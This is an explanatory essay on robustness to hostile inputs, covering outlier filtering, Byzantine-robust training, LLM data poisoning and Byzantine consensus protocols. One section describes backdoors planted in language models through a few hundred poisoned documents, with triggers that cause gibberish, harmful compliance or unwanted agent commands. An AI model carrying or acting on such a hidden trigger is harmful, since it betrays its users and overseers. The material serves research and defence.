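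The group also tested its filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. A plot of the two main directions of variation in the data resembles a map of Europe, but adding a small number of false points ruins the resemblance. The filter largely restored the map, but it also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, and a small honest group that differs consistently from the majority looks much like a hostile one.

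### What robustness costs

The filter needs a lot of data. With a million honest reports on 10,000 tanks, chance alone would raise the largest variance to about 1.2, so a limit of 1.05 would reject honest data. With 100 million reports, chance would raise it to only about 1.02. According to the 2018 analysis, the filter needs about d/ε² reports, apart from logarithmic factors, which is 100 million here. Robustness adds little to this requirement, because the average of n honest reports has an error of about √(d/n), and even a plant with no hostile devices would need 100 million reports to get the error down to 0.01.

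Related problems can require more data. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) analyses an algorithm that alternates between fitting a regression and filtering. The amount of data it needs grows almost in proportion to d, compared with d² in the earlier analysis. But the new bound also contains a factor of 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million when ε is 1 percent.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes computational-statistical gaps, where the data contain enough information for an accurate estimate but no known efficient algorithm can extract it. For the filter, the gap is between ε and ε√log(1/ε), a factor of about two in the plant, compared with the factor of about a hundred that separate medians lose. If the opponent can only add false reports, a refined filter closes the gap. If the opponent can also remove honest ones, Diakonikolas and Kane report a proof that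 no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages can close it. Most known methods work this way, but the proof does not cover every algorithm.

Larger hostile shares are harder to handle. The breakdown point is a poor guide here, because it is higher for the separate medians (1/2) than for Tukey's median (1/3). *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector* (Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan, 2022) gives a fast method that also has a breakdown point of 1/2, and its error is larger than the filter's by a factor of only about √log d. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) uses polynomial optimisation to achieve the best possible error, up to constants, for any share below one half, but for bell-curve data the running time and the amount of data required both grow rapidly as the share approaches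 that limit.

*Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, October 2026) derives the smallest error that any method can achieve, however long it takes to run. A hostile fraction ε reduces the effective number of reports from n to n(1 − 2ε) and adds an error of order ε√log(e/(1 − 2ε)). If 49 percent of the devices were hostile, the plant would need 50 times as much data. The added error would be about 1.1, ignoring constant factors, while the separate medians could be off by about 206. Both effects vanish smoothly as ε goes to zero, so the best achievable loss does not jump.

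All these figures assume that the controller does not need to know how accurate its answer is. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that knows only that ε is at most 5 percent. It can estimate the temperatures essentially as well as if it knew ε exactly. But if it must also state a region that contains the true values with 95 percent probability, and that region should be small when few devices are hostile, the region's width shrinks only as 1/√log(n/d), even if every device is honest. Halving the width means raising the ratio of reports to tanks to its fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10¹⁶. A controller that knew every device to be honest would need only four times as many reports to halve the width. Computation is a further barrier, because for the same broad class of algorithms, the data or computing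 time needed grows exponentially as the region narrows.

This is a smaller goal in the sense of the first section. The controller can avoid the problem by assuming that 5 percent of devices are always hostile, but then its stated margin of error can never fall below the minimum that assumption implies.

### Whether the filter is a new kind of design

By the first section's test, the filter does not change the form of the design for a controller that averages whole reports. It adds a loop around the existing average and removes few or no reports when no hostile devices are present. Dalalyan and Minasyan's method gives each report a weight instead of removing it. They prove the stronger result that, if ε shrinks fast enough as data accumulate, their method's error approaches that of the plain average, including the constant factor. So P3, the claim of a difference in kind, again looks false.

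The filter is also fairly easy to reuse. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) shows that changing one parameter is enough to keep a family of such methods working when the points that aren't outliers are slightly wrong too, as with miscalibrated sensors. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) uses a filter inside an algorithm that learns to classify data.

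A plant already split into 10,000 separate controllers, one per tank, is different. Each controller can sort its readings and take the median without a record of which device sent which reading. The filter needs that record because it looks for devices whose small errors line up across tanks. No clipping limit or trimming rule inside the separate controllers can replace the filter, since every such rule has a worst-case error of at least 1.27. To use the filter, the engineer has to keep the readings labelled by device and bring them together in one place, which changes how data flow through the plant. This example supports the argument for starting over, because making the best possible repair to each of the 10,000 controllers does not produce the best design for the plant.

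The right design also depends on what counts as a component. The filter's guarantee holds if hostile devices falsify only their own reports and leave the other 99 percent of reports alone. Suppose instead that every device has a separate sensor for each tank, and an opponent controls a random 1 percent of the sensors. The chance that a given report contains no false reading is 0.99 to the power 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Practically every report is partly false, so the filter's guarantee no longer applies, but the separate medians still keep the error for each tank within about 0.013 degrees.

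## Training a model when a few contributors or documents are hostile

In distributed training, a server sends the current version of a model to n workers, which may be computers in one data centre or hospitals that want to keep their patient records private. Each worker tests the model on some of its own data and sends back a gradient, a list of proposed changes with one entry for each model parameter. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the model slightly and starts the next round. A gradient is like a device's report on 10,000 tanks, except that a modern model can have billions of parameters and an error in one round carries over into the next.

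### Why no fixed weighting survives one hostile worker

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single hostile worker can control any fixed weighted average, just as one sensor controlled the tank's plain average. Suppose the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where the V's are the gradients and the λ's are weights other than zero. If worker n wants the result to be U, it sends

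Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

and the sum comes out as U.

In a simple example, a server trains a two-parameter model by averaging updates from three equally weighted workers. The honest workers send (1, 2) and (3, 2). The third wants the model to move in the opposite direction, by (−2, −2), so it sends (−10, −10). If the server cuts that worker's weight to 1 percent and splits the rest equally between the other two, the worker can get the same result by sending (−398, −398). It needs to know the other updates to hit its target exactly, but it can wreck the model without knowing them.

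The server can avoid this result by examining the gradients before deciding which to use. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server uses only the gradient with the lowest score. With one parameter and five workers, one of them hostile, the gradients might be 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 100. Each score then uses two neighbours. The gradient 1.1 has the lowest score, 0.05, while 100 has a score of about 19,500.

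Counting only near neighbours matters once two workers are hostile. If the scores used all distances, one hostile worker could pull the centre of the whole set away from the honest workers' gradients by sending a very distant one, and the other could propose that new centre and have it selected.

Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of hostile workers and n is the total, so tolerating one hostile worker takes at least five workers and tolerating ten takes at least 23. The proof also limits the error in the honest workers' gradients. With one hostile worker among five, their typical error must be below about 24 percent of the true gradient's length. That length shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its best state, so the guarantee eventually stops holding unless the workers use more data in each round.

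Krum also discards most of the honest gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures the resulting error with a coefficient κ, the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average to the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from that average. With f hostile workers out of n, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is about 0.01 for one hostile worker in a hundred. Krum's κ in that case is at least 0.98, because it outputs a single gradient instead of averaging the 99 honest ones.

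Practitioners usually prefer MultiKrum, which averages the gradients with the lowest scores. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust. If it keeps the n − f lowest-scoring gradients, their bounds put its κ between 0.04 and 1.33 in the same example. When f is zero, this version of MultiKrum is the plain average, so it meets the first section's test for keeping the old form. Krum fails that test because it picks a single gradient whatever the value of f, but the example gives no reason to think that this change of form was necessary.

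### Small deviations over many rounds

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a hostile gradient can do damage without being an outlier, contrary to what early defences assumed. Like the hostile devices in the previous section, the paper's hostile workers stayed within the normal spread of honest gradients but all deviated in the same direction. Krum could even favour such a gradient, because an honest one is usually far from the centre in at least a few of its many coordinates, while the hostile one is slightly off in all of them. With 20 percent of workers hostile, the attack cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent, and it worked against Krum, the trimmed mean and a combination of the two.

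*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that any rule for combining workers' gradients can be left with a permanent error if it treats each round separately. When a share ε of the workers is hostile and honest gradients have variance σ², this error can be of order εσ²/μ however long training lasts, where μ measures how sharply the model's loss rises around its best state.

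As with the 10,000 tanks, errors in one direction add up faster than random ones. Over 10,000 rounds, a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation per round adds up to ten times the typical total random error, so a server that tracks each worker over time can detect it.

Their remedy has two parts. Each worker sends a running average of its own gradients, known as momentum, which many training programs already use in some form. An average over about 100 rounds cuts the variance of honest messages roughly a hundredfold and leaves a hostile worker about a tenth of the room to hide in. The server then starts from the previous round's result, limits how far any message can lie from it, and averages. This is Huber's clipping applied to whole gradients, and with no limit it becomes the plain average again. (Karimireddy and colleagues note that the cost of methods like the previous section's spectral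 filter grows with the square of the number of parameters.)

After T rounds, the remaining squared gradient is at most of order

√(σ²/T × (1/n + ε)).

At ε = 0 this is the usual rate for plain averaging. If one of 100 workers is hostile, the bracket doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, so reaching the same bound takes about twice as many rounds. That slowdown is substantial but gradual, and P3 fails again. However, the proof for the clipping rule covers hostile shares only up to 10 percent, and its constant factor of 4,000 is far too loose for an engineer to use in predicting performance.

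Memory helps only if the same workers stay hostile. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set can be hostile in each round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) handles workers that switch less often, using a method whose memory covers, on average, a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with T. With a longer memory, a worker's past behaviour would still count against it after it had become honest.

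### When honest workers hold different data

Defences against unusual gradients can harm a model even when nobody is hostile. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models to read handwritten digits, using data in which one digit made up about half the examples, a second about a quarter, and so on. Models trained with Krum or either of two kinds of median learned only the two most common digits and reached 75 percent accuracy, because gradients from rare digits looked like outliers. Models trained with clipping or the trimmed mean avoided this failure.

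The difficulty is worse when workers have different kinds of data. A hostile hospital can send exactly the gradients that an honest hospital with unusual patients would send, so the server can't tell them apart. Keeping a longer record of each hospital's gradients doesn't help, because the honest hospital's also differ from the rest in every round.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how much error remains. With momentum, the squared gradient falls to a floor of order

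κG² / (1 − κB²)

and can get stuck there. G² measures how much honest gradients still disagree when the model is at its best for all honest workers together, and B² measures extra disagreement that grows with the size of the overall gradient. Momentum removes a similar term caused by random noise, but not this one. Ruan and colleagues also constructed cases in which the floor is unavoidable for this family of methods, so a better proof would not lower it.

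If B is zero and one worker in a hundred is hostile, the best possible κ gives a floor of about 1 percent of G², ignoring constant factors. If four of 17 workers are hostile, the floor is about 44 percent of G². As the hostile share goes to zero, the floor does too, without a jump, so this is a smaller goal in the first section's sense.

Guarding against hostile workers can make a model worse even when every worker is honest. Ruan and colleagues trained image classifiers with 17 honest workers and compared robust rules with plain averaging. When the workers had similar data and noisy gradients, the robust rules did almost as well as averaging if momentum was used. When the workers had very different data, the robust rules did noticeably worse with or without momentum.

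### The 250-document study

An outsider who publishes a web page can influence a language model if the page ends up in its training data, although they cannot send a server any gradient they like. Earlier studies of hostile documents usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 hostile documents into each data set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half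 and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

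Anthropic describes the implanted behaviours as simple and low-stakes. The study did not give any model a hidden goal or test whether the gibberish would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also added hostile examples during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training, to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Again, the number of hostile examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

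A plausible reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger. The model learns nothing from them about what should follow it, so adding more of them does not counteract the hostile ones. In the tank, by contrast, every honest sensor measures the same temperature that the hostile sensor misreports.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial mathematical explanation, using a model small enough to solve exactly. If the model can only reweight fixed features of its input, an attacker with a hundredth of the hostile data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn new features, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong, because the model learns to detect it. Either way, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes. But the trigger must still get stronger as the hostile share falls, so the result does not fully explain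 why a constant number of hostile documents would be enough.

### How far the number generalises

Later work also suggests that the number of hostile examples matters, but not that 250 is enough in every case. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to implant a hidden action in an AI agent with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 hostile examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. Using 750 examples did not guarantee success even when they made up 49 percent of the data. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of scale than the pretraining study.

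*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on hostile pretraining documents learned to run an unwanted command, and still did so after entirely clean further training turned them into agents. When hostile text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and the trigger was something that could occur in an ordinary request, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 percent of test prompts, compared with 13 percent for the smallest (600 million).

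With a rarer kind of trigger and only 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of the data, the figure for the largest model was 1.4 percent, from a single training run. The effect was weak even though 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish. Because Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text throughout, their experiment can't show whether the effect depends on the number of documents or on their share of the data.

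An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated what would happen to text planted in public comment sections. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 72 percent of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters. At those rates, about 0.13 percent of the pages an attacker tried would yield a document in the data, so getting 250 documents through would take about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation.

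They also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean text, their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the bias and the larger ones kept under 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they measured an action tied to a trigger, whereas clean text can contradict a general preference. Neither trend necessarily holds for other behaviours.

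### When a percentage is the wrong measure

A tolerance stated as a percentage hides how many hostile documents it allows. Suppose a developer could guarantee that hostile text makes up at most 0.001 percent of the training data. With the data sizes from the 2025 study and its average of 1,680 tokens per hostile document, that guarantee would mean:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Hostile documents allowed |
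|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1,548 |

The smallest model would be safe from the gibberish attack, since the attack failed even with 100 hostile documents. The largest model's training data could contain six times as many as the attack needs. As data sets grow, any fixed percentage above zero eventually allows enough hostile documents, so for this kind of damage the worst-case loss does jump in the limit. Percentages may be similarly misleading for running agents if misbehaviour can spread between them.

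The hostile share of the data is still the right measure of the threat to a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data without a trigger and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the hostile share. In the simplest theory, it should grow as the square of that share, because a small shift away from the best parameters barely worsens prediction. The measured exponent, however, was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples, because a limit loose enough for the model to learn from them also lets hostile data influence it more.

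Both findings can hold for the same model. If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts, ruining the answers to those prompts hardly changes the average error. The theory of robust gradients guarantees only a low average error, so its guarantee can be correct without ruling out this damage. Tightening the clipping limit would not fix this, and treating unusual documents as outliers risks losing rare honest ones, as happened with the rare digits.

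Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly every hostile document, and that checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical. They suggest isolating the agent from the rest of the machine, restricting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky actions, but tested none of these. All three can be applied to an existing model without retraining it.

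## Agreement among computers when one of them may lie

The training defences in the previous section rely on one honest server to combine the workers' gradients. If that server might fail or turn hostile, several computers have to share its job, and they must agree on the result.

Suppose a bank keeps its account balances on several computers, called replicas. All start with the same balances and run the same program, which always gives the same result for the same sequence of requests. Their records therefore stay identical as long as they process every request in the same order. If an account holds $100, it can cover a withdrawal of $80 or one of $50, but not both, so the order determines which one succeeds. The replicas must agree on which request is next, even when some have failed and messages arrive late.

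Barbara Liskov's group at MIT designed Viewstamped Replication in the 1980s to tolerate crashes. In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Liskov (2010) recalls that the group deliberately ignored lying replicas because crashes were frequent and simpler to handle. The group's system from the late 1990s, PBFT, tolerates Byzantine faults, including replicas that lie. It follows the same general plan, so the differences between the two systems are a good measure of what it takes to tolerate a lying replica.

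### Three machines or four

If f of the n replicas may have crashed, the group can't wait for more than n − f answers before it approves a request. A set of replicas large enough to approve a request is called a quorum. The next decision may come from a different quorum, because the replicas that didn't answer may have been slow rather than crashed.

With crash faults, any two quorums must share at least one replica, which can pass on what the earlier quorum decided. Two sets of n − f replicas share at least n − 2f members, so the requirement is n − 2f ≥ 1, or

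n ≥ 2f + 1.

With Byzantine faults, a single shared replica might be a liar. The overlap must contain an honest replica even if all f hostile ones are in it, so n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), which introduced PBFT, gives an equivalent argument. Of the n − f replicas that answer, f may be lying, and the honest ones must outnumber them.

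For f = 1, this means three replicas to tolerate a crash and four to tolerate a liar. Three are too few for a liar because it can get the other two to act on conflicting requests. Suppose the replicas are A, B and C, A is the liar, and an account holds $100. A tells B that the next request is to pay the money to Ann, and tells C that it is to pay Bob. The network between B and C is slow. B can't wait for C, which may have crashed, so B acts on its own approval and A's, and pays Ann. C does the same and pays Bob. The two quorums overlap only in A. If A signed its messages, B and C can later compare them and prove that A lied, but both payments will already have gone out.

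With a fourth replica, D, a quorum has three members. Any two quorums now share at least two replicas. At least one of these must be honest, and an honest replica approves only one request as the next.

If messages are unsigned, one liar can prevent agreement even when every message arrives promptly. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports having been told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and must attack in case the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor, the same reasoning makes Lieutenant 2 retreat, so two loyal officers do opposite things. With three lieutenants, each can follow the majority among the order he received and the orders the other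 two report.

Lamport and his co-authors extend the result to larger armies by having each of three generals simulate up to m others. Any scheme that let 3m generals cope with m traitors would then also let three cope with one, which is impossible. Approximate agreement, such as choosing attack times within ten minutes of each other, is just as hard. But if messages arrive promptly and carry signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can cope with any number of traitors, because they can show one another the conflicting orders.

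Guarding against liars is a more gradual change than the step from three machines to four may suggest. In a group of 100 replicas, a crash-tolerant protocol needs quorums of 51. Any two such quorums share at least two replicas, so if there is only one liar, at least one shared replica is honest. To guard against ten liars, the bank raises the quorum to 56, and to guard against 33, it raises the quorum to 67. The number of machines stays at 100, while the quorum size rises gradually with the number of liars tolerated, much like the number of readings dropped from a trimmed mean.

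### What a message has to prove

More than the quorum size must change. In Viewstamped Replication, a client sends its request to one replica, the leader, which numbers it and forwards it to the other replicas. They add it to their logs and confirm. Once f of them have confirmed, the leader carries out the request and replies to the client.

A hostile leader can ruin this scheme no matter how many replicas there are, because the client accepts the leader's reply without checking it. So P2 (a design that is best when all components are good fails badly when one is bad) holds here, as it did for the plain average.

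PBFT replaces the exchange with a longer one:

1. The leader sends the numbered request to the other replicas.
2. Each of them tells all the rest which request it received under that number. A replica moves on once it holds 2f such messages that match the leader's.
3. Each replica announces to all the others that it has got this far. It carries out the request when it has 2f + 1 of these announcements, counting its own.
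4. The client waits for f + 1 identical replies, at least one of which must come from an honest replica.

The second step keeps the leader from getting two different requests accepted under one number. The third makes sure a decision survives if the leader is later replaced.

This takes many more messages. Leaving out those to and from the client, Viewstamped Replication with three machines needs four messages per request, while PBFT with four machines needs 24. To tolerate ten faults, Viewstamped Replication needs 40 messages among 21 machines, and PBFT needs 1,860 among 31. Later designs avoid most of this growth. *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines in PBFT, but only in proportion to it in the newer protocol HotStuff. However, HotStuff needs eight rounds of messages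 per request, compared with five in PBFT.

Replacing a bad leader is harder too. When the leader goes silent in the crash-tolerant system, the other replicas combine the logs of f + 1 replicas, which together contain every completed request. This works only if replicas report their logs truthfully, since a hostile one could hide a completed request or invent a new one. PBFT replicas therefore keep the signed messages from earlier steps, and a new leader has to use them as evidence for its account of earlier requests.

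A hostile leader may also do harm without going silent. It could use up the supply of request numbers by jumping to a huge one, so PBFT replicas accept only numbers within a limited range. It could also slow the system down while working just fast enough to avoid suspicion. The later protocol Aardvark therefore replaces leaders that fall below an expected speed.

Liskov presents PBFT as an extension of Viewstamped Replication. By the first section's test, though, it looks more like a change of form, because an engineer can't turn Viewstamped Replication into PBFT just by changing a setting or adding a part. The messages, the client's software and the procedure for replacing leaders are all different. PBFT is a stronger example for P3, the claim of a difference in kind, than any example from estimating a single quantity.

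But the change stays within one layer, so the bank's program for handling deposits and withdrawals can be the same in both cases. Castro and Liskov ran a standard file service on top of PBFT and found it only 3 percent slower than the usual version on a single machine, partly because PBFT uses slow public-key signatures only when something goes wrong. They note that a hostile replica can still leak the data it holds. They also recommend giving replicas different software, passwords and administrators, because the guarantee assumes that replicas fail independently.

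### A single crash already shrinks the goal

One of the best-known results in distributed computing shows that agreement can be hard even when no machine lies. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) consider machines that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same value. The network delivers every message correctly, but a message can take any length of time to arrive. The only possible fault is that one machine may crash. The paper proves that, however many machines there are, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both that they never disagree and that they always finish.

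The underlying difficulty is that the others can't tell a crashed machine from a slow one. The proof calls a situation undecided if both outcomes are still possible, and shows that the machines can stay undecided forever:

1. Some starting situation is undecided. Suppose instead that the inputs always fixed the outcome. Take a set of inputs that leads to 0 and change one machine's input at a time until the outcome is 1. At some point, changing a single machine's input flips the outcome. But that machine might crash before sending anything, and the others would then behave identically in both cases, so the outcomes could not differ.
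2. From any undecided situation, it is possible to deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still be undecided. Otherwise there would be a moment when the outcome depended only on the order in which one machine handled two events. If that machine fell silent just then, the others would have to decide without knowing the order, and they could not be right in both cases.
3. Repeating the second step delivers every message sooner or later, but the machines never decide.

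The protocol never reaches agreement in this endless run, even though no machine crashes. This happens because it must be able to continue without any one of the machines.

This is a smaller goal in the first section's sense. If no machine can crash, each one can wait until it has heard from all the others and then apply the same rule, but the possibility of even one crash removes the full guarantee. An engineer with a crash-tolerant system has already accepted this loss, so it can't be attributed to guarding against liars. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always finishes if most of the machines are running when it starts and none of them crashes afterward.

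They did not think their result made agreement impossible in practice, and pointed to two ways around it. One is to make an assumption about timing. PBFT relies on timing only to finish, not to keep the replicas in agreement. If the network becomes very slow, the replicas may stall, but honest ones never carry out conflicting requests. They resume as long as delays do not keep growing indefinitely. Castro and Liskov warn against relying on timing for agreement itself, because an attacker could then slow down honest replicas until the others expelled them, and slowing a replica down is usually easier than taking it over.

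The other way is to use randomness. When the machines are evenly split, each tosses a coin, and eventually enough of the tosses match to break the tie. Early protocols of this kind, by Michael Ben-Or and Gabriel Bracha, finish with probability 1 even when some machines lie, but *Revisiting Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Computation with Optimal Resilience* (2020) notes that their expected running time is exponential. The chance that 31 separate coins all land the same way is about one in a billion. Later protocols are much faster because they use cryptography to give all the machines a shared coin.

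### Equivocation and trusted parts

In the double-payment example, A succeeds by telling B and C different things. This is called equivocation, and a simple tamper-proof counter in each machine can prevent it. The counter stamps every outgoing message with a number and never uses the same number twice. A can then get only one message stamped as its first, so it can't send one version to B and another to C.

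Two earlier systems had used devices like this to bring the number of machines down from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, proved that the devices were not enough by themselves. The systems also depended on transferable signatures, which anyone can check, even on a forwarded message. The same three machines show why both are necessary when delays have no limit:

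- With signatures but no counters, A can sign one order for B and a different one for C, as in the double payment.
- With counters but no transferable signatures, B can lie about A. Suppose A is honest and says to pay Ann, but its message to C is slow. B tells C that A said to pay Bob. B has not contradicted itself, and C can't check the claim. C can't safely ignore it either, because A might really have said so to B and then crashed.
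- With both, A can't sign two conflicting orders and B can't forge A's signature, so three machines are enough.

Clement and colleagues then showed how to convert a crash-tolerant protocol into one that survives Byzantine faults without adding machines. Each message carries a number and signed copies of everything its sender has sent and received. The receiver runs its own copy of the sender's program on that history and accepts the message only if the program would have produced it. It checks every message in the history the same way. A hostile machine can therefore only send what an honest one might have sent or stay silent, and the original protocol already tolerates silence.

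The converted protocol sends no more messages than the original, but its messages keep getting longer. Clement and colleagues say the method is impractical as it stands, and suggest saving work by reusing earlier checks and agreeing on checkpoints. The method still matters to the argument for starting over, which holds that adding measures to an old design will not lead to the best one. The conversion wraps the old program in a new layer and leaves the program itself unchanged, so it is an addition by the first section's test, and it achieves the smaller of the two machine counts.

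Naama Ben-David, Benjamin Chan and Elaine Shi corrected the scope of this result in 2022, showing that the conversion does not work for randomised protocols in general. Rerunning a program can confirm its calculations but not its coin tosses, so a hostile machine could claim whatever tosses suited it. The correction matters because randomness is one of the two ways around the 1985 impossibility result. An engineer who relies on timing assumptions instead can still convert a deterministic protocol. *TNIC* (2025), which describes a network card with both counters and signatures, still overstates the result by saying that the conversion is always possible.

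When a machine reads a temperature sensor, the other machines can check what it did with the reading but not the reading itself. It can therefore report a false 1,020 degrees to everyone, consistently and with a valid signature. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021) distinguishes weak agreement from strong agreement, in which only the inputs of honest machines count as valid. Preventing equivocation, together with signatures, is enough for weak agreement whenever the faulty machines are a minority, but it is not enough for strong agreement with that many faulty machines. Preventing equivocation thus makes the machines agree on what each sensor reported, but they still need something like a median to deal with false reports.

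Engineers have found several practical ways to prevent equivocation. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) uses shared memory in which each machine has an area that only it can write to and all the others can read. *Recipe* (2025) uses trusted hardware to run crash-tolerant protocols in hostile settings with 2f + 1 machines.

All of these methods still depend on a trusted part. *uBFT* (2022) states that this part may crash but must never behave in a Byzantine way, and recommends making it as small as possible. If someone compromises the counter inside A, the double payment works again. The bank has therefore assumed that no counter is hostile, an assumption it was unwilling to make about whole machines. The assumption is easier to justify for a counter, because such a simple device has far fewer places for a mistake or an attack than a server does.

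The saving can also be partial. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, observe that equivocation requires a liar and two honest machines that hear different things. A channel that delivers the same message to two machines at once prevents equivocation among those three. For each group size from 2f + 1 to 3f, they work out roughly how many of these channels are necessary and sufficient, so a designer can gradually use fewer machines by adding channels.

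There is a similar trade between kinds of fault when messages arrive within a known time. In 2026, Kamp, Loss and colleagues presented an efficient protocol that works whenever

2t + s + r < n,

where t machines may lie, s may fail to send some of their messages and r may fail to receive some. A liar uses up as much of the group's tolerance as two machines with bad connections. Ten machines could cope with nine bad connections and no liars, with seven and one liar, or with one and four liars. Under these conditions, a lie costs twice as much as a lost message, and there is no sudden jump between the two.

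### When more than a third are hostile

PBFT guarantees nothing once more than f of its 3f + 1 replicas are hostile. *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Li and Mazières, 2007) describes a campus where four replicas decide which ID cards open which doors. An attacker who controls two of them can open any door without leaving a record. The attacker can also invent requests and undo completed ones.

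Their own protocol, BFT2F, gives the same guarantees as PBFT with up to f hostile replicas and weaker guarantees with f + 1 to 2f. In that range the system may stop. If it continues, the attacker may split the honest replicas into groups with different histories, but each history contains only requests that someone really made. On the campus, an attacker could go on using a card that the administrators had cancelled, but could not open new doors or avoid leaving evidence. The extra protection slowed the system only slightly.

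The value of this guarantee depends on what the system controls. At a bank, someone with $1,000 in an account could withdraw it at one branch and again at another. In a railway signalling system, two groups of replicas that each tracked only half the trains could cause a collision. To guard against this, Li and Mazières suggest a trusted device that sends a regular signal through the system, so that trains can sound an alarm if the signal stops arriving.

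Designers can also choose which kind of failure they would rather risk. In the group of 100 replicas, a larger quorum makes conflicting decisions harder but lets fewer silent machines bring everything to a halt. The overlap argument gives these limits, provided that clients also insist on approval from a full quorum:

| Quorum size | Liars it can survive without conflicting decisions | Silent machines it can survive without stalling |
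|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 49 |
| 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 80 | 59 | 20 |
| 100 | 99 | 0 |

A hostile machine can also stay silent, so the full guarantee holds only up to the smaller of two numbers, how many lying machines the system can tolerate and how many silent ones. With 100 machines, that smaller number is at most 33, which gives the familiar one-third limit. A bank that would rather close for a day than pay out twice might require 80 machines to agree, and accept that 21 hostile machines could shut it down.

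The one-third limit also depends on assuming that messages can be arbitrarily late. With a known limit on delays, published results seem to conflict. A 1983 protocol by Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong tolerates 99 percent hostile machines, while other work proves that 50 percent is too many. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the clients that read the system's output. The 99 percent figure holds only if clients watch all the time and pass on the messages they see. A client that has been offline may be unable to tell the real history from one that a hostile majority made up in the meantime.

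Sridhar and colleagues found a protocol that avoids conflicting decisions even when up to 99 percent of machines are hostile and clients are sometimes offline, as long as the clients relay messages to one another. It guarantees progress only while fewer than half of the machines are hostile.

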